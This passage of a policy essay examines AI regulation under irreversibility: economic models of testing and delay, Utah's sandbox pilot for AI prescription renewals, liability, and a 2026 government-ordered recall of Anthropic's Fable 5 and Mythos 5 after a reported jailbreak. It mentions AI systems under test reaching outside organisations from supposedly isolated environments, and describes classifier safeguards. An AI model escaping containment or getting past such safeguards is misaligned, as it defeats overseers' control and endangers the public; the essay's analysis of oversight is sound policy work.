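This doesn't transfer easily to model weights, because a developer can't publish them to only two thirds of the world. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls *x*. If the developer can choose only between publishing to everyone and publishing to no one in the first period, it must again compare 4 with 2.

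Gans accepts that lab learning works when conditions in the lab resemble those in the market, as with many drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Generative AI might demotivate students at first because it makes assessment harder, but later help them through personalised teaching. A short test could detect only the first effect, and so delay a system that was harmless overall.

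He also finds that if governments invest in limiting the damage, for instance through better cyber-security, they have less reason to rush reversible adoption to learn about its dangers, because finding a danger early is less useful when it does less damage.

### Testing when developers and regulators disagree

The argument so far has assumed that everyone agrees about the chance of danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) instead assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and that the regulator can't observe how optimistic they are.

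Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm. Suppose society puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 30%, and so expects 12 of damage a period. That is more than the benefit of 10, so society would rather not release the system without learning more. A developer who honestly puts the chance at 10% expects a tax bill of only 4 and releases it. A tax set in advance could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator would have to know how large the correction should be. If it asked developers for their estimates, they would gain by overstating the danger, because more pessimistic developers would pay less. Taxes on realised harm also fall short when the harm is greater than the company can pay.

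Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator decide in two stages. It first allows a full release if the expected harm is low enough, and otherwise limits the system to a test group. The group should be larger when the information from the test is more valuable and smaller when the test is more harmful. The regulator then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. It doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the cap on users applies whether the developer is optimistic or pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues see a similar pattern in Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

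A small test group can make a dangerous trial tolerable. If a dangerous system in the worked example did 400 of damage a period, a full-scale trial would produce an average loss of 70 in the first period, and being able to switch the system off afterwards would do little to make up for it. A trial with one user in a hundred would reduce that loss to 0.7. If the smaller trial still showed whether the system was dangerous, the total gain would be 7.3.

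That calculation depends on harm growing in proportion to the number of users, as it does in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues. The assumption is plausible for a tutor that gives every pupil slightly bad advice, but it is a poor fit for an AI model that could help somebody make a dangerous virus, because one malicious user could do nearly all the damage. A trial with a few thousand ordinary customers probably wouldn't include that person, so it would end without incident and the regulator would learn very little about the worst risk.

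If a release can't be reversed, the two decisions become one, and the regulator either permits the release or forbids it. Guerreiro and colleagues get this result by giving the second period no weight, so later information has no use in their model. The result seems to support requiring prior approval before a developer publishes weights, but it leaves out the option value of waiting. Their regulator permits a release whenever its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm. In the original example, the regulator would grant the permit even if a few months in a lab could have revealed the truth and made waiting the better choice.

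### Setting a limit when the company knows more

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator knows even less. They consider a company that learns privately as it develops a technology, for example by training ever larger models. The regulator doesn't know what the company is learning, how fast, or whether it is learning anything. Progress is irreversible because people can't unlearn how to build something. The company is also willing to go further than the regulator would on the same evidence.

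They look for the rule that does best in the worst case, whatever the company learns. Their answer is to charge the company a fixed fee to take part, then let it experiment freely up to a hard limit.

The regulator can leave the company alone below the limit because the company's decisions to stop are trustworthy. If the news is bad enough to make a company with a large appetite for risk give up, the regulator would have wanted to give up too. A tax on each additional step could make the company stop when both it and society would have been better off continuing.

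A lab's decisions to continue are less trustworthy. Suppose a lab trains a larger model every few months and nothing terrible happens. Each quiet period makes it just confident enough to carry on, though a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that without a hard limit, there may be no bound on how bad the outcome is for the regulator. In the November 2025 version of their paper, they add that a little learning can lead to worse results than none.

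The limit can change only in response to what the regulator learns, so the company's growing confidence isn't a reason to raise it. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't want a permanent limit, and say that holding up progress for ever would be "a different kind of tragedy".

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend free experimentation even with something irreversible, because in their model progress is the main source of information. A regulator who stopped all development would learn little by waiting. This puts them closer to Gans than to Acemoglu and Lensman. But in Gans's model any sign of danger reaches the regulator, while in Koh and Sanguanmoo's it may reach only the company.

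Quiet periods also have very different consequences in these models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, ten uneventful years are a good reason for society to adopt faster. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's, a record without accidents may lead a company to go too far. Both can be right, depending on the danger. Ten years without an accident are reassuring about a danger that would probably have caused one by then, but much less so about one that only the next, more capable AI system could pose.

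All four papers are theoretical, and none measures how quickly people learn about the harms of AI or what they learn from. Both probably vary with the harm. Specialists can test in a lab whether a model gives competent help with making a virus, so waiting for their results may be very useful. The effect on exam results of giving every pupil an AI tutor will show up mainly in schools, so people may learn almost nothing about it by waiting a year. A regulator who asks whether an act is irreversible should therefore also ask how anyone would find out that it was a mistake.

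### When delay is irreversible too

The option argument assumes that waiting keeps other choices open, which isn't always true. The worked example includes the benefits that people miss in the first period, but it assumes that nothing else is lost and that the system will be just as useful in the second period.

Suppose instead that delay does further permanent damage worth 5, perhaps because the system would have helped doctors contain an outbreak while it was still small. Waiting to learn the truth is then worth 8 − 5 = 3, so releasing now, worth 4, is better. Competition can also reduce the value of waiting, because a rival may publish an equally capable model in the meantime, in which case the delay protects nobody.

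Sunstein's own criticism of strong precautionary rules applies here, because a rule against every act that might cause irreversible harm could forbid both granting a permit and refusing it.

A defender of waiting can reply that preserving an option is worthwhile only if the option is worth more than what the delay destroys. Delaying a homework tutor by a month deprives pupils of a month of help, while delaying a system that detects sepsis by a month might lead to deaths. The developer can still release either system next month, so waiting preserves a choice in both cases, but it sacrifices far more in the second. The reply is sound, but it means that regulators have to estimate a system's benefits as well as the severity of the harm.

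### When better information doesn't favour caution

A mathematical objection comes from Larry Epstein, who showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information doesn't always make a rational person more cautious today. His theorem concerns how the future value of doing slightly more of the risky activity now depends on what people will later believe. Better information spreads those later beliefs out, because people end up more confident one way or the other. People should do less of the activity now if this spread lowers the average value of the extra activity, and more if it raises it.

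*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies this reasoning to a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how severe the damage will be. It finds that scientific progress leads people to cut back earlier only if their "prudence" is more than twice their risk aversion. For a utility function *u*, which describes the satisfaction someone gets from consuming an amount *c*, absolute risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′ and prudence is −*u*‴/*u*″. In a family of functions that economists often use, risk aversion equals *γ*/*c* and prudence equals (*γ* + 1)/*c*, so the condition becomes *γ* + 1 > 2*γ*, or *γ* < 1. Economists commonly assume values above 1, in which case better science would be a reason to consume more now.

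Expecting to learn more about a risk can be a reason to take less precaution now. A family that will find out in June whether the father's job is safe can wait until then to decide how far to cut its spending. If it were never going to find out, it might start saving today. Similarly, a society that expects good information about a pollutant can plan to respond later. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich accept that the irreversibility effect supports precaution, but conclude that precaution has a weak economic basis because there are other effects too.

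These results are less of a problem for model weights than for pollution, because they concern choices about how much to do, such as how many tonnes to emit. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for all-or-nothing choices, and publishing a file is close to one. A developer that can't undo a release can't use what it learns afterwards, so learning the truth leaves the value of releasing at 4 but raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's prudence, provided that the information arrives whether or not the developer publishes.

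*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and in particular whenever information becomes more valuable as people have more flexibility to use it. It fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one date to another, since they won't give up much today for a better choice tomorrow. The spread of AI through schools or offices is a matter of degree, like pollution, so the critics' objection has more force there than for a single decision to publish.

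Even for publication, a regulator can't justify waiting forever by repeating the argument every year. Suppose it refuses a permit for a year so that testers can examine the model, but the testers never get funding. The chance of danger is still 20%, and people have gone a year without the benefits. If the testers are no more likely to get funding next year, another refusal would be the option worth only 2 in the example.

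## How regulatory sandboxes work and what they have shown

In the worked example, the most valuable choice was a reversible trial that revealed whether the AI system was dangerous. A regulatory sandbox is supposed to provide that kind of trial for products that would otherwise conflict with the law. Whether it does depends on how many of a failed trial's effects can be undone and how much officials learn from the trial.

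*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea of regulatory sandboxes to Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who based it on clinical trials of medicines. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, opened the first sandbox in 2016 for companies with new financial technology. Regulators around the world copied it, and some have since adapted it to AI.

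### From application to exit

Utah's AI programme is easy to follow because the state publishes its agreements. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company applies by explaining what its product does, who would use it and which state rule hinders it. For a medical product, the office asks outside clinicians to review the proposal and discusses it with a working group from the state's medical licensing board. Most applicants have to revise their plans several times. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement.

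The office's admission test comes close to sorting by reversibility. The office is less willing to test a product the more harm a wrong answer would do and "the harder that harm is to undo". In one pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health is allowed to treat mild acne with creams but not to prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. The office rules nothing out permanently, but it demands more evidence as the risk rises.

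An agreement relaxes particular rules for one company and one product. Privacy law, criminal law and the patient's right to sue still apply. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it. Companies file monthly reports, which the office audits.

The newer pilots, in which AI systems diagnose and treat patients, have strict stopping conditions. A company must report a severe injury, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every decision. Other violations are treated more leniently. Utah's agreement with ElizaChat, a mental-health app for teenagers, gave the company 30 days to fix the problem if the app provided therapy that requires a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. The office can also end any agreement at any time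 and for any reason.

The exemption ends when the trial does, however well the product performed. Only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the underlying rule, so a successful trial achieves little unless one of them acts on it. The office reports its findings to the legislature every year. In 2025, a few months after the ElizaChat agreement, Utah passed a law, which the office had supported, setting standards for mental-health chatbots in general.

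### Relaxing rules in the EU, Utah and Texas

Sandboxes under the European Union's AI Act are rather different. Article 57 requires member states to set up sandboxes where companies can develop and test AI systems under supervision before selling them. Article 58 requires broad access, with priority for small companies. But Ahern stresses that regulators can't relax the legal rules for participants. Companies mainly get advice on how to comply with them.

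Two articles make partial exceptions. Article 57 protects a company from administrative fines if it follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, though the company remains liable for any damage it does to others. Article 59 lets some public-interest projects reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

Ahern doubts that this will attract many companies. Joining is voluntary, participants may worry about confidentiality, and finishing the trial doesn't create a legal presumption that the product complies with the Act. Companies can get that presumption by following official technical standards instead. Ahern also fears that national regulators will interpret the Act differently and that companies will choose the most convenient regulator.

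Article 60 allows real-world tests outside a sandbox only if people can effectively reverse and disregard what the AI system predicts, recommends or decides. That is a sensible requirement, but a decision that is reversible at first can become irreversible later. If an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the employer can put her back on the shortlist the next morning, but probably not after somebody else has started the job.

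Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. In May, EU negotiators agreed to move the deadline to 2 August 2027, as FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* reports. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The final version, in force since 27 July 2026, keeps the main compromises from May, according to A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

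The Omnibus also postponed the Act's duties for many high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027. Under the old timetable, the sandboxes and those duties would have started on the same day, leaving companies no time to prepare in a sandbox before the duties applied. The gap is now four months, which is still short for a supervised trial.

Texas's sandbox is more like Utah's than the EU's. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets approved companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences or permissions normally required. Participants report every quarter, and the state can't prosecute them for breaking a rule it has waived for the test. A company might get three years of regulatory relief in Texas, an initial year in Utah, and mostly advice in the EU.

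### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's best-documented trial involves Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. Patients with long-term conditions often need a doctor to approve another few months of the same pills, and many wait weeks for an appointment or run out.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the process for renewing a prescription. A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The AI system checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any change in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it passes the case to a physician.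 The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

Utah agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice for these renewals, along with some of its rules on remote medical care. The agreement lists 192 drugs and leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The AI system can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

The agreement planned to reduce human review in three phases:

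- For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, the AI system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians check all of them afterwards.
- After that, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month.

This is a cautious design, but the original rule had a serious flaw because it counted prescriptions for different groups of medicines together. The list includes vitamin E and hay-fever tablets as well as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. In principle, 250 patients renewing vitamins could have moved the blood thinner into the second phase. The office has since changed the rule so that each group needs its own 250 prescriptions, and it must still approve the move.

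The choice of drugs also caused trouble. On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was safe to continue because a physician was still approving every renewal.

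Two weeks later, however, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing flecainide from the list. Flecainide is a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms in some patients. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about the list. The memorandum also proposed asking patients on blood thinners extra questions about bleeding and requiring a recent blood test for anyone taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

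Those proposals are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's defence of the pilot. It argues that Doctronic doesn't need every patient's full medical record, partly because the list already excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, yet it calls for laboratory results for several drugs on the list. The state and its advisers had put at least a few medicines under rules that were too light. They found this out while physicians were still checking every renewal, which supports starting slowly.

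TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the main results Utah has released from the first five months. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. Physicians thought 69% of the referred cases needed a human and that the system had been too cautious about the others.

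In a batch of 1,000 requests with those proportions, the AI system would recommend 720 renewals, and a physician would want more information about roughly 65 of them. During the first phase, the physician can ask for it before the patient gets the pills. In the third phase, if the AI system hadn't improved, those 65 renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, and a physician would review only a handful of them later. Much of the pilot's present safety therefore comes from the physicians. The 65 patients wouldn't necessarily come to harm, though, because a physician may want another blood test without having spotted a dangerous mistake.

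Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher agreement rate, 97%, when a second physician's opinion also counts. Physicians disagree with one another, so it would be unreasonable to expect an AI system to agree with all of them. But the choice of figure matters because Utah's newer treatment pilots need at least 95% agreement before they can move to lighter review, which 97% would meet and 91% wouldn't. The Doctronic agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate.

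After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

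The office also admitted that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Those benefits could be large, because published estimates link failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But nobody has yet shown that patients take their medicines more reliably with Doctronic than without it. The first term ends in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office.

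### Evidence about innovation and harm

Most research on outcomes comes from finance and measures how participating companies fare. Cornelli and colleagues (2024) compared companies that entered the FCA's sandbox with similar companies that hadn't. After entry, participants raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about half. Ahern suggests that investors welcome the lower regulatory risk.

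The successive groups make this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a boom in financial technology would affect both groups being compared. Selection is still hard to rule out, because the FCA chose the participants and might have picked companies that investors would soon have noticed anyway. More money for participants also does not necessarily mean more innovation overall, since some of it may have come at the expense of rivals outside the sandbox. Ahern adds that policymakers report mixed findings on whether sandboxes increase competition, and that sandboxes take a lot of staff time to help a small number of companies.

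None of this shows whether customers were safer. Investors might pay more for a company because its product is safe, or because the regulator has lowered the cost of selling a risky one. To measure how much harm sandboxes prevented, researchers would need to know what would have happened if similar products had gone on sale without a supervised trial, and nobody has made that comparison for AI. Ahern notes a general shortage of research on whether sandboxes work.

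Utah's separate sandbox for legal services has published complaint rates, which at least concern customers. But people complain only about harm they notice. A tenant who gets bad advice and loses her flat may assume her case was weak, while another may complain about a delay even though the advice was excellent. A low complaint rate suggests that rude staff and lost documents are rare, but it is much weaker evidence about mistakes that only another lawyer would recognise.

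### What a sandbox contains

A cap on users limits how many people a faulty product can hurt, but not how badly it can hurt each of them. A death from a wrongly renewed heart drug would be as permanent as the one the medical adviser caused, even if Utah ended the pilot immediately.

Regulators therefore shouldn't call a product's harms recoverable just because they can stop the trial. Utah relies on its exclusions to keep out the most severe harms and on its phases to limit how many patients are exposed. Neither would help much with an AI system that a single user could use to harm thousands of people outside the trial.

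An isolated test environment is supposed to keep the AI system being tested away from people outside the test, while a regulatory sandbox mainly produces plans, approvals and reports. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explains that these records can document the procedure a company followed but don't establish that the technology is safe.

Singh and colleagues propose that reviewers trust a safety claim only as much as the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. For example, a developer might test a software agent thousands of times in an isolated environment and keep perfect records, but never check whether the agent can reach the internet. The records may be good evidence of how the agent behaves on the test tasks, but they are poor evidence that the test can't hurt anyone outside it, because no one has tried to break the isolation.

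In 2026, AI systems under test reached real outside organisations from environments that testers believed were isolated. Developers therefore need to show that containment works before they rely on it, for instance by having an independent team try to break out. Testing a model dangerous enough to need isolation could itself do irreversible harm, so it makes sense to require this evidence before the test starts.

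### Who pays when a trial hurts someone

On paper, a patient harmed in the Doctronic pilot keeps every legal remedy she would otherwise have had. The agreement waives some state enforcement but does not restrict private lawsuits. It also requires Doctronic to cover any losses the pilot causes the state.

Doctronic, however, claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Officials noticed this by May, several months after the pilot started, and proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The state now bars participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to insure against it or show that they can cover the cost. A court might have refused to enforce the old terms, but a patient who read them could easily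 have given up on a claim before asking a lawyer.

Tran argues in *Who Foots the Bill* that preserving the right to sue isn't enough. In many legal systems, an injured person must prove the company was at fault, often by showing that it broke a safety rule. If the regulator has suspended that rule, compensation becomes much harder to win this way. It may also be hard to show how an AI system reached its answer, and a small company may not have the money to pay.

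Tran therefore wants the state to help compensate people without requiring proof of fault, as some countries do for rare vaccine injuries, partly because a government shares responsibility for an experiment it approves and supervises. But taxpayers would then be covering a private company's mistakes, which might make the company less careful. A government could reduce that problem by paying the patient promptly and then recovering the money from the company if it was at fault.

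### Capture, easy cases and small trials

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. A sandbox brings officials and companies into close contact, and the officials may want the programme to look successful. Ahern sees a tension between a financial regulator's job of limiting risk and its newer job of encouraging innovation. Tran adds that companies can shop around for the most lenient sandbox, which may push governments to loosen their rules.

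Utah's office has to get another agency's signature, consults outside clinicians and publishes its agreements. Officials also told the medical board that the state had no interest in any company's financial success. The board's complaint suggests these safeguards weren't enough at the start. Some of the most useful corrections to the Doctronic pilot came after outsiders had read the agreement and objected. Publishing the terms before a trial begins would let outsiders object while the terms are still easy to change.

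Another complaint is that regulators choose easy cases. Utah says it began with prescription renewals because the task is narrow and the safety question is simple to state. That is a reasonable place to start, and the state has since moved on to harder tasks such as diagnosing acne. The danger is reading too much into early success, since good results from renewing blood-pressure prescriptions wouldn't show that an AI system can safely choose a new antidepressant. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again.

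The small size of the trials is a harder problem, because they are likely to miss rare harms. If a product seriously harms one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 2.5% among the 250 patients in the original first phase and about 12% among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases.

Even a perfect record would leave a lot of doubt. If none of *n* patients is seriously harmed, statisticians can usually say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,250 patients, that limit is one in 417. If the product later served 200,000 people, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 480 people seriously harmed.

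Supporters of small trials can reply that researchers don't have to wait for injuries. Disagreements between the AI system and a physician are much more common, so a few hundred cases can reveal a pattern that might eventually hurt someone. This is probably the best argument for Utah's first phase, but it works only for mistakes that the physician can see. The reviewers in the Doctronic pilot judged each renewal from the information that the AI system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might approve the renewal too, and this would count as agreement.

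The American College of Physicians objects to letting AI systems approve prescription renewals on their own, because a renewal request is sometimes a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A missed chance may not cause visible harm for a year or more. By then, the trial could be over and physicians might be checking only one renewal in 20.

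## Correcting harm after the fact

Suppose an AI system renews a woman's heart pills without asking about her new breathlessness, and her condition worsens for a year. Correcting the mistake requires several things that a legal right to sue doesn't guarantee. Somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the renewal. Somebody also needs the power to stop the system from treating other patients the same way, and enough money to compensate her.

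### When liability is enough

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asks when society should control risks through lawsuits and when it should set safety rules in advance. His answer depends on whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it did, whether it would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits work best when companies know more than officials, can pay, and expect their victims to sue. They also tend to be cheaper to run, because courts act only when somebody complains, while a regulator has to check careful companies too.

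Consider a tool that screens job applications, and a hosted model that helps someone attack a city with a virus.

The hiring tool's supplier probably understands it better than any official. A regulator would struggle to write detailed rules for screening both bakers and bookkeepers, so the supplier's better knowledge is a reason to prefer liability. The developer of the other model also knows its own product best, but governments know more about biological weapons and who is trying to get them, and they keep some of that knowledge secret. The developer may therefore judge the danger poorly.

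The two cases differ most clearly in whether the company responsible could pay for the harm. If the hiring tool costs 1,000 applicants £5,000 each in lost wages, the total is £5 million, which a healthy company or its insurer can cover. Now suppose the virus attack would do £1 trillion of damage, and the model raises the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000. The expected damage is £100 million a year. But if the developer is worth £10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most £1 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for £5 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the developer more than it saved.

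Relying on lawsuits is a weakness in both cases because people who are harmed may not sue or may be unable to prove their case. A rejected applicant gets a two-line email and can't see that the tool marks down anyone with a gap in their career. If only one in 50 applicants sues, the supplier expects to pay £100,000, which gives it little reason to spend £500,000 on a repair. The families of people killed in an attack would notice the harm, but they might be unable to show that the model made a difference, because the attacker may have used textbooks and several other models, or may never be caught.

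Inspecting every hiring tool before sale would take a large staff, but holding a separate trial for every rejected applicant would also be expensive. Only a few companies train models that might help with a virus attack, so inspecting those models would cost little compared with the possible damage.

Harm from hiring tools therefore looks correctable afterwards if applicants can find out what happened to them, but no court judgment could make up for the attack. Many risks will fall in between. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause. For hiring, a modest rule might require suppliers to keep records and publish rejection rates by age and sex, and leave the rest to the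 courts.

Shavell's determinants concern how well each system makes companies take care. They don't cover whether anyone can stop a harm once it has started, which is easier with hosted models than with most products.

### What a provider can do

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early plan for handling dangers that emerge only after a developer has released a model. The plan covers preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction, and recovery. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the plan's corrections. A provider can restrict users, slow their use, remove a capability or feature, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. It can combine these, but it needs continuous monitoring and should decide beforehand what would trigger each one.

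The mildest correction that works is usually the best, but the provider needs information to find it. If one customer is using a model to write fraudulent emails, the provider can close the account. If he opens another under a false name, the provider may have to change the filters for everyone. It can also return users to an earlier version of the model, which helps only if an update introduced the fault.

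Filters have since become much more elaborate. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin for error. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This is a kind of rollback for a single question, and it disrupts the user far less than losing access to Fable 5 entirely.

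Monitoring also has drawbacks. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admitted that this policy hurt it with customers. A provider that keeps no records offers more privacy but may be unable to trace a reported harm.

O'Brien and colleagues also discuss disincentives to correction, including harm to the company that makes it. A provider that withdraws a popular model may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same fault, which gives it a reason to choose a milder correction than the evidence warrants. Governments may therefore want the power to order a withdrawal.

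### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government used such a power in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) in Fable 5. Amazon notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive then raised the matter with White House officials on 11 June, during a call arranged to discuss something else.

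The two sides describe the next day differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without government permission, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. But it complied, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

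Less than five hours is very fast for a worldwide recall. Companies that resold access had to act too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon's cloud service told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that requests to Fable 5 through the web-hosting company Netlify were failing by the next morning.

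The recall was also much broader than the government's order, which restricted only foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. Restricting particular users is supposed to be one of the milder corrections, but a provider can do it only if it knows who its users are. Otherwise, it may have no option between a warning and a complete shutdown.

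Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers who lost access to Fable could switch to Opus 4.8 and accept weaker results. Others said they couldn't. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian engineers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a company that falls behind in such a fast-moving market can't catch up.

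That description comes from a litigant and echoes the test for a preliminary injunction, but Legion may be right that money wouldn't fully repair a lost market position. Some allied governments had a different problem. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that they were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A hospital network that stays vulnerable for two more weeks could suffer an attack that a later apology wouldn't undo.

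Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, more than two weeks after the models were turned off in a single evening.

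Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the correction still inconveniences users slightly.

It is disputed whether the recall of Fable 5 was justified. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed a few software flaws and, in one case, code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that result holds, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and removing Fable 5 left attackers with equally good tools for that purpose.

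Those are the company's own tests, and it had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed disproportionate to the findings. The public evidence favours Anthropic on this jailbreak, but it doesn't show whether officials had other reasons for concern that they couldn't publish.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the government based the order on its evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were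 extremely strong.

Anthropic controlled the servers and so could stop the model, but the government's authority to do so was less certain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but notes that export law fits model weights best, and that a hosted model's weights never reach ordinary users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because "releasing" a technology under existing rules generally means handing over something like source code, and users receive only answers to their questions.

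R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. The speed of this recall suggests that a provider's servers can be one, at least when the provider obeys. If Anthropic had gone to court instead, the government might have needed weeks to learn whether it could enforce the order.

*AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and fellow member of Congress Nathaniel Moran have proposed. The act would make developers of the most advanced models keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down in an emergency. Anthropic evidently had that ability already, but it and the government had no agreed standard for using it. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak by how much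 it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

Every such switch also endangers the people who depend on the model. A week before the recall, a presidential memorandum said no company should be able to disable an AI system that US national security staff rely on unless the government knows and approves. Just Security points out that Washington then had Anthropic cut off US allies in the same way.

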